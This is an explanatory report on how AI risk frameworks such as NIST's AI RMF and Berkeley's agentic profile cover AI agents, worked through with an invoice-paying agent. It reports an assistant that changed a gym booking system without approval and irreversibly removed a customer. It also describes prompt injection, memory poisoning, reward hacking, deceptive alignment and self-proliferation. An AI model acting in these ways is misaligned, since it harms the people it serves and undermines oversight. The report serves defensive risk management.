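# Risk management frameworks for agentic AI: what they cover and whom they are written for

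## What is an AI risk framework, and what changes when the AI can act?

An AI risk management framework is a published guide to identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems. Standards bodies, governments, security associations and research organisations publish them. Most are voluntary, though a contract or law can oblige an organisation to follow one. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

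*The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a talk by the head of NIST's AI research and standards division, describes how quickly AI has changed. Before 2022, AI mostly meant predictive models, which classified or recommended things and left a person to interpret the results. Chatbots arrived in late 2022, and people acted on their answers. In 2023 came copilots, assistants inside everyday software that drafted text and suggested next steps while a person approved each move. Agents, which followed in 2024 and 2025, plan and carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for an instruction at each step. NIST published its framework in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Schlenoff calls governance approaches from the predictive era "brittle" in the agentic one, and adds that no consensus standards for agents exist yet. An organisation that wants to use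 agents has to piece together guidance from several documents, most of which were not written with agents in mind.

### Agents, risks and controls

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, with limited human direction at each step. NIST's January 2026 *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* describes an agent as one or more generative AI models plus "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to its tools.

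Scaffolding is ordinary program code. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a database, a web browser and a mail program. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffolding stops it. NIST confined its questions to agents that can affect "external state", meaning lasting changes outside the agent system itself. A chatbot that only looks up documents before it answers falls outside that scope.

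The developer builds a model or an agent, and the deployer uses it in an organisation or offers it to users. One company can be both, and often several companies are involved, with one firm's agent running on another firm's model.

Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how severe its consequences would be, most simply by multiplying the two. A one-in-ten chance of losing $5,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $500,000 both have an expected loss of $500, but few managers would treat them alike, because the larger loss might close the firm.

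A threat is something that could cause harm, however likely or unlikely it is in a given organisation. Forged email is a threat to everyone with a mailbox, but its risk to a particular company depends on who reads the mail there and what that reader can do next. Threats are often attackers' actions, but they don't have to be. NIST's notice covers manipulated models and models with hidden backdoors, but also uncompromised models whose own behaviour does damage, for instance through specification gaming, where a model satisfies the letter of its objective in a way nobody wanted.

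Frameworks reduce risk through governance measures and technical controls. A governance measure is a rule, role, policy or decision process that determines who may do what and who is responsible for it. A technical control is a mechanism in the system that prevents, limits, detects or reverses an action. For example, a rule that only the personnel department may read salary files is a governance measure, and the folder access setting that enforces it is a technical control. Organisations often have one without the other, such as rules that no software enforces or settings that nobody is responsible for.

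### Six kinds of reference document

The documents in the table turn up together in advice about AI agents, although they belong to different kinds.

| Kind | Document | Publisher | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process framework | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (AI RMF, also NIST AI 100-1) | NIST | January 2023 | Sets out the activities through which an organisation manages AI risk |
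| Profile | Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | NIST | July 2024 | Adapts the AI RMF to generative AI |
| Ranked risk list | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security | December 2025 | Names the ten risks to agents that its contributors rank highest |
| Knowledge base of attacks | ATLAS | MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation | 2021, with regular updates | Records how attackers go about attacking AI systems |
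| Control catalogue | Special Publication (SP) 800-53, Revision 5 | NIST | September 2020 | Lists security and privacy controls for information systems of every sort |
| Certifiable management standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | December 2023 | Sets requirements for managing AI that an outside auditor can check |

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of the replies to NIST's notice, lists the AI RMF, SP 800-53, ATLAS and OWASP among the references that respondents cited. It also lists NIST publications on secure software development and on "zero trust", a design in which no user or program gets access just because it is inside the network. Citing a document in a filing takes little effort, so the list is better evidence of which documents people mention than of which ones they use.

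ATLAS and the AI RMF have different standards of completeness, so either could be complete without doing the other's job. ATLAS would be complete if it recorded every known method of attacking an AI system, but a company that read all of it would still not know who may approve an agent's launch or how much loss the board will accept. The AI RMF would be complete if it had a place for every activity that managing AI risk requires. It includes security assessment under the function that NIST calls Measure, but does not list the attacks to test for. A list of attacks does not provide the mechanisms that block them, so an engineer turns to a catalogue such as SP 800-53 for those.

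The other kinds have limits that follow from their form. A profile makes little sense without the framework it adapts. A top-ten list intentionally leaves out other risks so that busy developers will read it. ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how a company manages AI, so a certified company can still have a badly configured agent.

Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) write in *Agentic AI Security*, a survey of attacks and defences, that NIST's generative AI profile provides baseline guidance but is still being adapted to autonomous agents.

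### What acting adds to the risks of a text generator

A text generator can produce falsehoods, insults or dangerous instructions, but its output does harm only when somebody reads it and acts on it. The reader is therefore a safeguard, though an unreliable one. An agent can act on its output without a reader. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with its Five Eyes partners. The guidance sorts the risks of agentic AI into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

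Agents have all the weaknesses of the language models inside them. The most important is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring email to download malware. The same email could at worst cause a chatbot with no tools to produce a misleading summary.

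An agent's risk therefore depends heavily on its tools and permissions. A tool is anything the scaffolding lets the model operate, and a permission sets what the model can do with it, such as whether it can access one mailbox or all of them, or change a record as well as read it. Permissions can matter more than the model's sophistication. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, says in a framework for its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. An attacker who takes control of an agent also gains its permissions. Chhabra and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a mid-2025 exploit against Microsoft Copilot, in which an email containing crafted instructions could make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action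 by the user.

An agent can also cause harm while staying within its permissions. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the incident definitions in federal information security law and in NIST's own incident guide do not fit such cases. The definitions suit intrusions and policy breaches, but harm done by an agent with valid credentials may involve neither, so a team that monitors only for break-ins will see nothing unusual.

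Many agents store notes about past tasks and consult them later, so an error in the notes can affect later tasks. In a chatbot without memory, a false statement in one conversation does not affect the next. An attacker who gets a false entry into an agent's notes, a technique called memory poisoning, can influence its actions weeks later, when the message that planted the entry is no longer in view. An honest mistake in the notes persists in the same way.

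Agents can also delegate. Some create subtasks or subagents to complete complex work (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), and an organisation may connect agents from different suppliers. At each handover, it may be unclear whose authority the receiving agent is exercising and whether it should believe the sender. Chhabra and colleagues cite tests by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94.4% of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection, 83.3% to backdoors in retrieved material, and all of them to attacks that exploited trust between agents. These tests used 2025 models, and the percentages will have changed since. Still, more agents were vulnerable to attacks through trusted agents than to the other two kinds, which is a reason for caution because defences against outside attackers do not help much when a harmful instruction comes from a trusted agent.

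Some actions cannot be undone. A user can delete a bad draft written by an AI, but may be unable to recall an email it sends or a payment it makes to a foreign account. In August, after a report by ABC News, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a low-stakes case in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. Without approval, the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. No attacker was involved; the assistant pursued the user's goal in a way the user had not thought to forbid. In its notice, NIST asks how far developers have got with "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of unwanted actions.

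Finally, errors can compound before a person sees them. Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. A 20-step task then runs without error with probability 0.99²⁰, about 82%, and a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.9% raises the 50-step figure to 95%. Princeton argued in a filing to NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%. Real steps are not independent, which can help or hurt. A good agent rechecks its work and repairs some errors, which makes these estimates too low. But a wrong result at the third step can become the premise of the fourth, and everything after it may be consistent with the mistake. Someone using a chatbot sees each answer before asking the next question, while the person responsible for an agent may see only the final result or a monthly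 report.

### An accounts-payable agent

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare what each document contributes. A medium-sized manufacturer buys parts from several hundred suppliers. Its accounts-payable department, which checks and pays suppliers' bills, uses an AI agent for the routine work. One firm developed the language model, a software vendor built the agent on it, and the manufacturer is the deployer.

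The agent has three tools. The first lets it read the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, reminders and notices of changed details. Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can send text that reaches the model. The second lets it look up and edit supplier records, including the bank account the company pays for each supplier. The third lets it issue payments through the company's bank. The agent also keeps notes on each supplier from month to month. Its standing goal is to pay correct invoices on time. In the initial set-up, no employee confirms individual steps. A clerk reviews a list of completed payments at the end of each week, and the finance director is accountable for the department.

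### "Super intelligence" in US federal documents

Readers of the American documents will notice a change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was given 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

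For now the new term covers the same technology as the old one, because the order takes its definition from the existing statute. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that the scope of federal law will not change unless Congress amends it. The alert also warns of problems if federal terms come to differ from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes.

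Readers are most likely to be misled by the AI industry's use of "superintelligence", which typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Federal documents now apply the term to much simpler systems. The OCC's framework, for example, includes a simple rules-based program for starting transactions as an example of an "SI agent".

Usage is still uneven. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both terms on the State Department and Department of Energy websites in December. California Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

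NIST is preparing control overlays, which are selections from the SP 800-53 catalogue adjusted to one kind of system. Two of the planned overlays concern single agents and groups of agents. The project, originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), became NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* on 20 October, but its earlier publications kept their titles. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is also a new heading for an existing page, the institute's long-standing topic page on AI, where the AI Risk Management Framework still appears under its original name.

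## What do NIST's framework and its generative AI profile ask, and of whom?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is about forty pages long and has two parts. In the first, NIST explains what it means by risk, whom it is addressing and what makes an AI system trustworthy. The second, the "Core", contains 72 short statements of what an organisation that manages AI risk well will have in place. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 adds suggested actions to 49 of them.

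### The intended readers

NIST addresses "AI actors", a term it takes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI actor is anyone with an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, from planning through data collection, model building and launch to daily operation. NIST divides these people into two audiences. The primary audience does or oversees the hands-on work, from designing a system to testing and using it, and drives the work on risk. A separate audience includes trade associations, standards bodies, researchers, advocacy groups, end users and people whom a system might affect. NIST expects them to inform the work on risk rather than run it, for example by describing effects that insiders would miss or by proposing limits on what a system may do.

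The framework doesn't separate its two audiences clearly. NIST's *Appendix A* describes ten kinds of task that AI actors perform and lists end users among the people who deploy AI, although the main text puts them in the audience that only informs. Readers can find their own place in the framework more easily from the task list than from the two audiences. In the accounts-payable department, the finance director handles governance and oversight, whoever bought the agent handled procurement, and the clerk handles operation and monitoring. The software vendor and the model's developer are third-party entities. The suppliers are affected parties, because a wrong account number would leave them unpaid, but they have no say unless the manufacturer asks them.

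NIST says that people who test AI systems are "especially likely to benefit" from the framework, and it gives them work at every stage, from questioning the assumptions behind a design to tracking incidents after launch. It groups this work under "test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (TEVV). Testing and evaluation measure how a system performs, verification checks it against its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use.

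As a best practice, NIST recommends that the people who verify and validate a model be different from those who build or use it, and ideally also from those who test and evaluate it. A large bank can staff all these roles, but a manufacturer with a small finance department can't. NIST acknowledges that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges and lets any user choose parts of the framework, but it doesn't say which parts a small firm should do first.

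NIST aimed, among other things, to write plainly enough for senior executives, officials and others who are not AI professionals, but with enough technical depth for practitioners. The text serves managers better than practitioners. For example, it defines robustness but gives engineers no procedure for testing it.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST leaves risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives, to the organisation and any applicable laws or sector rules. It does describe seven characteristics of a trustworthy system.

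The other characteristics depend on a system being valid and reliable. A valid system has been shown to do its intended job, and a reliable one keeps doing it without failure for a given time under given conditions. The payables agent would have to match invoices to orders correctly, in the year-end rush as well as in a quiet week. NIST also includes accuracy and robustness under this characteristic, and notes that the two can be in tension.

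A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. For an agent that makes payments, property is the obvious concern. A secure and resilient system keeps out unauthorised users, withstands unexpected events and returns to normal afterwards. NIST's examples of security concerns are inputs crafted to make a model err, poisoned training data, and the theft of models or data. They do not include prompt injection, which is unsurprising because the text dates from January 2023.

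Accountability and transparency form one characteristic, which relates to all the others because it is difficult to check whether an opaque system is secure or fair. Explainability and interpretability form another. NIST distinguishes three ideas here that are often confused. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it reached that decision and what the result means for the user. If the payables agent paid the same bill twice, a log of its tool calls would show what happened but might not show how the model came to treat the second copy as a new invoice.

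The remaining two are privacy and fairness. A privacy-enhanced system protects confidentiality, anonymity and people's control over information about themselves. Under fairness, NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias. Systemic bias comes from institutions and their habits, statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, and cognitive bias comes from the people who design a system or read its output. All three can arise without prejudice. For example, the payables agent might regularly pay small suppliers late only because their invoices come in unusual formats.

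These characteristics can conflict. NIST mentions conflicts between privacy and interpretability, and between accuracy and interpretability. It does not rank the characteristics, and asks only that people settle such conflicts openly and with a justification that fits the context. The manufacturer would face a conflict when it designed its logs, because a complete record of every email the agent reads helps an investigator but also exposes suppliers' bank details to everyone who can open it.

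### The four functions, with an example of each

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and habits that an organisation needs for all its AI systems. In Map, the organisation establishes what a particular system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm, and then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead. In Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks it has mapped. In Manage, it decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, and prepares for things going wrong. Most users would begin with Govern and then move to Map, but NIST says the functions are neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence.

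Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories, which are the 72 statements. A subcategory describes a result in a sentence or two but doesn't specify what evidence would prove it. The examples below show one subcategory from each function, with the kind of evidence an auditor might reasonably accept for the payables agent.

Govern 1.6 covers keeping an inventory of AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. The evidence for this is the inventory itself and a person whose job includes keeping it current. The generative AI profile suggests that an entry could include the origin of the data, known faults, who oversees the system, and which version of which underlying model it uses. The manufacturer's entry for the payables agent should therefore change when the vendor switches models. An auditor could check the inventory by looking up a few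 AI subscriptions from the company's expense records.

Under Map 3.5, an organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. If the manufacturer writes down that a clerk reviews completed payments every week, it has defined and documented a process. It would still have to assess that process, perhaps by putting twenty false payments into a test copy of the weekly list and counting how many the clerk notices. Even a good result would have limited value, because the clerk sees the list after the money has gone. The wording of Map 3.5 does not require approval before an action, so a company can satisfy it with oversight that comes too late to prevent a loss.

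Measure 2.7 calls for evaluating and documenting the system's security and resilience. The natural evidence is a dated test report that states which version was tested, which attacks were tried, how many succeeded, and what the company changed afterwards. A report that predates the last model update is weaker evidence, since the new model may respond differently to the same attacks.

Under Manage 2.4, the organisation has mechanisms to override, disconnect or deactivate a system whose results don't fit its intended use, and people know who is responsible for using them. For the payables agent, a convincing file would name an employee with the authority and access rights to cut off the payment tool, and state the conditions for doing so. It would also include the record of a drill, with the time it took. NIST's wording includes "understood", which an auditor can test by asking the clerk what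 to do if the agent starts paying strangers on a Friday evening. The company also needs a way to pay its suppliers while the agent is off.

### Twelve risks of generative AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, applies the Core to generative models in any sector. It begins with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. In a footnote, NIST suggests that these could be grouped into technical risks from the model itself, misuse by people, and risks to society or the wider ecosystem.

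| Risk | Meaning | Suggested group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated; often called hallucination | Technical |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Easier production of threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime | Technical |
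| Data Privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or unmasking of personal and sensitive data | All three |
| Environmental Impacts | Heavy use of energy and other resources to train and run models | Societal |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Amplified bias, unequal performance between groups, overly uniform output | Technical |
| Human-AI Configuration | Excessive trust or distrust, emotional attachment, treating a system as human | Misuse |
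| Information Integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including large disinformation campaigns | Misuse |
| Information Security | Easier hacking with AI's help, and new ways to attack AI systems | Misuse |
| Intellectual Property | Unauthorised copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Synthetic child abuse material and intimate images made without consent | Misuse |
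| Value Chain and Component Integration | Third-party data, models or software that users cannot trace or nobody vetted properly | Technical |

NIST links each risk to the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI. The Information Security risk, for example, affects whether a system is safe, secure and resilient, privacy-enhanced, and valid and reliable.

The payables agent's owner would spend the most time on five of the profile's twelve risks. The agent could invent an order number, which is Confabulation, and the clerk might trust the agent too much, which falls under Human-AI Configuration. Information Security, Data Privacy and Value Chain cover the open mailbox, the bank details and the two outside firms, respectively. But none of the twelve is a harmful action by the system. The list mostly covers the content a model produces, what people do with it, and what went into making it.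 If the agent sends $40,000 to the wrong account because it misread a correct invoice, the manufacturer has to file the error under Confabulation, which fits poorly.

### How the suggested actions work

The rest of the profile's main text consists of tables of suggested actions. Each table starts with a subcategory from the framework, and the actions follow, each with an identifier and tags for the risks it addresses. A last line gives the AI actor tasks that are relevant to the subcategory. In paraphrase, one entry looks like this:

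| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Subcategory | Measure 2.7: evaluate and document the system's security and resilience |
| Identifier | MS-2.7-007, the seventh action under Measure 2.7 |
| Action | Have a red team, people who play the attacker, test how well the system resists use as a weapon against other systems (writing malicious code, improving phishing messages), attacks on generative AI such as prompt injection, and attacks on machine learning in general, such as poisoning training data or copying a model by querying it |
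| Risks | Information Security; Harmful Bias and Homogenization; Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| Actor tasks | AI deployment; AI impact assessment; domain experts; operation and monitoring; TEVV |

A reader can therefore start from a part of the framework, a risk or a job. Starting from a job is the least precise, because tasks are listed for a whole subcategory rather than for each action. NIST warns that not every task applies to every action, and that an action for developers may be irrelevant to deployers. The manufacturer must work out for itself which actions are its responsibility and which are its vendor's.

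To carry out this one, it could send invoices with hidden instructions to a test copy of the agent and see whether any bank details change. The entry does not specify how many attempts to make, who should write them, or what success rate should delay the launch.

The final text of the profile contains 212 action identifiers, but published descriptions disagree on the number of actions. Some give a figure above 200, while *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives one above 400. The larger figure also circulated for the draft that NIST published in April 2024, and probably comes from there.

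| Function | Subcategories in the framework | Subcategories with actions in the profile | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 15 | 58 |
| Map | 18 | 9 | 39 |
| Measure | 22 | 16 | 72 |
| Manage | 13 | 9 | 43 |
| Total | 72 | 49 | 212 |

### The profile's declared limits

NIST developed the profile with a public working group that concentrated on four topics: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (the record of where content came from and how it has changed). The profile's 212 actions mainly address these topics. About one in six mentions provenance, and only one mentions prompt injection. This difference reflects what the group set out to discuss, not a ranking of dangers.

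The four topics also explain why 23 subcategories have no actions. Some of the empty ones matter a great deal for agents and for the people who approve them:

- Govern 2.3, on executives taking responsibility for decisions about AI risk
- Map 1.5, on setting the organisation's risk tolerances
- Map 3.5, on human oversight
- Measure 2.4, on monitoring a system's behaviour in production
- Manage 1.1, on deciding whether development or deployment should proceed

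The framework's subcategories still apply even where the profile leaves them out. NIST encourages organisations to use the framework and its online companion, the AI RMF Playbook, for generative AI as well, and says it may add the missing subcategories later. A company that works only from the profile's tables could easily conclude that human oversight needs no attention.

NIST's generative AI profile includes only risks for which there was empirical evidence at the time of writing, and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Its passage on biological weapons, for example, cites studies in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine provides, and limits that conclusion to the best models at the time of those studies. This rule keeps guesswork out of the profile, but the text becomes outdated as the technology advances. When the profile was published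 in July 2024, there was little experience with agents that handle a company's payments, so their failures could hardly have met NIST's standard of evidence.

### What there is for agents

Agents fall within the framework's scope. NIST defines an AI system as one that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, with varying levels of autonomy. This definition covers the payables agent, and an appendix on human-AI interaction describes arrangements from fully manual to fully autonomous. But the two documents contain little about the particular ways agents fail.

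The profile's most useful passage covers prompt injection. It separates direct injections, which an attacker types into the system, from indirect ones, which an attacker plants in material the system is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or, in the manufacturer's case, an invoice. NIST notes that researchers had already used indirect injections to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely.

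The profile is also fairly detailed about switching a system off. One action is to set up protocols that make deactivation possible. Four more, under Manage 2.4, cover setting criteria for deactivation, escalating incidents to whoever has authority over risk, repairing what went wrong, and planning how to tell the people who depend on the system. Elsewhere, NIST suggests documenting the effects of third-party plugins and testing fallback arrangements, which can include manual processing. An agent's owner could use all of these without changes.

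Other actions are relevant to agents but don't quite address the risks they pose. One is to record when people or other systems override the AI's decisions. For the payables agent, such a record would show which kinds of invoice it handles badly. But NIST suggests analysing the overrides for links to content provenance problems, which hardly matter in accounts payable. The phrase "autonomous agents" occurs once in the actions, where it is listed with reverse engineering and model theft as a security threat to the organisation's AI system and does not refer to the organisation's own agents.

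The profile's actions don't cover which tools a model may use or what permissions it should have with them. They also don't cover approval before an irreversible step, false entries in an agent's notes, instructions that pass from one agent to another, or ways of reversing a completed action. Most of these would fit within the framework. For example, a rule that a person must approve any change of bank account belongs under Map 3.5. The lack of actions under Measure 2.4 also matters less because Manage 4.1 has seven on monitoring after deployment and collecting feedback. An organisation that already knows how agents fail can find a place in the framework for each of its precautions, but an organisation without that knowledge won't learn it from the profile. Other bodies have since written profiles for agents to fill this gap.

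### Why NIST leaves the "how" open

The usual complaint about the AI RMF is that it sets out what organisations should achieve but not how. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, an entry in an online reference on software quality, makes the same observation neutrally, noting that the framework defines a process for managing risk, not a fixed set of controls.

NIST deliberately avoided prescribing detailed procedures. The attributes that guided its work on the framework include being "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and being applicable to any AI technology in any sector. A hospital that uses a model to prioritise patients and a manufacturer that uses an agent to pay bills can both define a process for human oversight, but a procedure detailed enough to help one would be wrong for the other. NIST also acknowledged in 2023 that experts did not agree on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk.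 Detailed instructions would therefore have had a weak basis.

The argument from diversity is convincing for questions whose answers depend on the organisation, such as how large a loss the manufacturer will accept. It is weaker for questions that thousands of organisations share, such as how to test whether an email-reading agent obeys hidden instructions. A sound method would be much the same for every company that runs such an agent, and few of those companies have the expertise to develop it.

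NIST has in effect conceded part of this by listing, in its roadmap for the framework, priority guidance that the framework lacks: how to develop reasonable risk tolerances, how to handle conflicts between the seven characteristics, how to combine people and AI systems in teams, and how to measure whether the framework works. How much of this guidance NIST takes on depends partly on its resources. NIST also admits in the framework that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where organisations cannot specify their risk tolerance.

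The Playbook partly answers the complaint by suggesting actions for the subcategories. For guidance on the mechanisms inside a system, engineers have to turn to control catalogues and the overlays that NIST is preparing. Because organisations can choose among the subcategories, customers learn very little from a vendor's claim to follow the AI RMF unless the vendor specifies which of the 72 subcategories it means and what evidence it has for each. This vagueness matters more where a law or contract gives credit for following the framework.

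### The revision

NIST planned from the start to update the framework, with a formal review no later than 2028. Before that review, the White House instructed NIST, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. NIST reports this in a notice above the online edition of its *Executive Summary* (2023).

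Of the three deletions, the one on diversity would change the Core most. The heading of Govern 3 is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, its first subcategory calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, and Map 1.2 calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity. The other subcategory of Govern 3, Govern 3.2, covers roles and responsibilities in overseeing AI systems and does not mention diversity. The terms "misinformation" and "climate change" do not occur in the Core, where the closest subcategory to climate change is Measure 2.12, on environmental impact and sustainability. The profile has much more on both subjects, since Information Integrity and Environmental Impacts are two of its twelve risks, but the instruction as NIST reports it mentions only the AI RMF. None of the deletions concerns agents, so carrying out the instruction exactly as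 written would leave the gaps in tools, permissions and approvals as they are.

NIST has not published the new version. On 24 August 2026, it still described a revised version as "in progress" in a notice above the text of version 1.0. Private users were still working from the old text in November, when *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) matched the framework's 72 subcategories with a separate set of controls for companies adopting AI.

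NIST's main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists no draft "AI RMF 2.0", although some websites describe one from April 2026 with a profile for agents. The story may come from a concept note that the page lists as released on 7 April 2026, for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The note outlines a document that NIST intends to write for operators of critical infrastructure that use AI of any kind. The version number is also doubtful, because under NIST's numbering scheme only a major revision would make the framework 2.0. The deletions might amount only to a minor revision, which would make it 1.1.

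## How have governance frameworks been extended to agents?

The government of Singapore and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley each published a framework for agents in early 2026, within weeks of each other. Both are voluntary guidance that organisations can use now. NIST moved more slowly. In October it joined two other federal agencies in publishing practices for incidents that agents cause, mainly for organisations that train or test the most capable agents. It also started a standards programme, outlined a future profile for critical infrastructure and reported on a workshop, but none of these includes instructions for a company running an agent.

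### The Berkeley profile

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. The 67-page profile, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues, adds recommendations for agents to each of the four functions of NIST's framework (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). The centre had already adapted the framework to general-purpose models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which left agentic systems to future versions. Five of the six people who wrote the agentic profile also worked on the earlier one.

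Madkour and colleagues argue that existing frameworks focus too much on the model. An agent's risks also come from its tools, its environment and the other agents it interacts with, so a model that passes its own tests can still cause harm once someone connects it to a bank account. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), a long summary for the advertising trade, describes many of the profile's voluntary recommendations as mandates.

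### Govern: six levels of autonomy

Under Govern, the profile recommends separate policies for agents. These should specify how much authority the organisation delegates, which tools an agent may use, and whether it may set sub-goals (intermediate aims that nobody gave it). Oversight should increase with autonomy, which the profile divides into six levels, from L0 (no autonomy, with a person in direct control) to L5 (full autonomy, with the user only observing). For L4 and L5, the profile recommends emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions.

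The payables agent does routine work, but it is close to L5 because the clerk sees payments only after they have gone out. If the clerk had to approve each payment, the same software would belong at a lower level. Managers can therefore reduce an agent's autonomy without changing the model.

A single level can also hide large differences in risk between tools. Looking up a supplier's record without supervision risks little, but changing the bank account in it could cost the company a month's payments to that supplier. The manufacturer would probably do better to rate each tool separately.

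Govern also covers incident reporting. The authors recommend automatic alerts to the people concerned when an agent behaves unexpectedly, malfunctions or nearly causes harm. They also recommend that organisations report incidents to the appropriate oversight bodies and add them to public collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the one that MITRE keeps alongside ATLAS.

### Map: the risks that agents add

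Many of the profile's risk categories also appear in NIST's generative AI profile, including discrimination, privacy, misinformation and misuse, but with agents the harm comes about differently. One agent's false output can become another agent's input, and then a third's. Malicious prompts can spread between cooperating agents like a computer worm. Memory makes leaks of personal data more likely, and the detailed logs that investigators need can become a surveillance system. The profile also predicts new inequalities between people with good agents and people with poor ones or none.

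They regard loss of control as the most severe category. It includes unsupervised execution, in which an agent acts too quickly and too often for the people or programs monitoring it to keep up. It also includes reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. For instance, if the vendor scored the payables agent on the share of invoices it paid on time, the agent might pay disputed bills to keep them from becoming overdue.

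The more dramatic risks in this category include self-proliferation, in which an agent acquires resources and spreads by itself, and deceptive alignment, in which it behaves well during evaluations while pursuing other aims. In one example reported by PPC Land, a scheming agent helps to draft its own safety rules and quietly favours ones with loopholes.

NIST left speculative risks out of its generative AI profile. The Berkeley authors required less evidence to include a risk, so they can warn about dangers before anyone has been harmed, but readers have to work out which warnings apply to them. Unsupervised execution is already a problem for a manufacturer, for example, while self-proliferation is mainly a problem for the firm that developed the model.

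The authors also warn that an agent's risk is more than the sum of its separate functions' risks. The payables agent, for example, both reads suppliers' emails and issues payments. A program that just reads the emails can do little harm, and one that just issues payments is manageable if only the finance department can instruct it. Combining the two lets anyone who knows the mailbox's address try to get paid.

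The Berkeley profile adds a recommendation on human oversight under Map 3.5, where NIST's generative AI profile has no actions. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a critical article on the Berkeley profile, the recommendation is for an organisation to set checkpoints at which a person must look at what the agent is doing. The trigger can be a number, such as how long the agent has run unsupervised or how many calls it has made to other software, or an event, such as a request outside its defined scope.

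### Measure: testing agents together

An agent that is safe alone may cause harm in a group, so one recommendation is to test agents in combination. Testers compare the group's results with those of individual agents that each work on a piece of the same task, to find out what the group adds. They also compare the results with human performance, where figures exist, and with the system's own earlier scores, to see whether it is getting worse.

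The profile also suggests testing agents under difficult conditions, such as partial system failures, scarce resources, deadlines and sudden changes in the environment. For the payables agent, a tester could take the supplier database offline halfway through a batch and see whether the agent waits, guesses the missing account numbers or pays some invoices twice.

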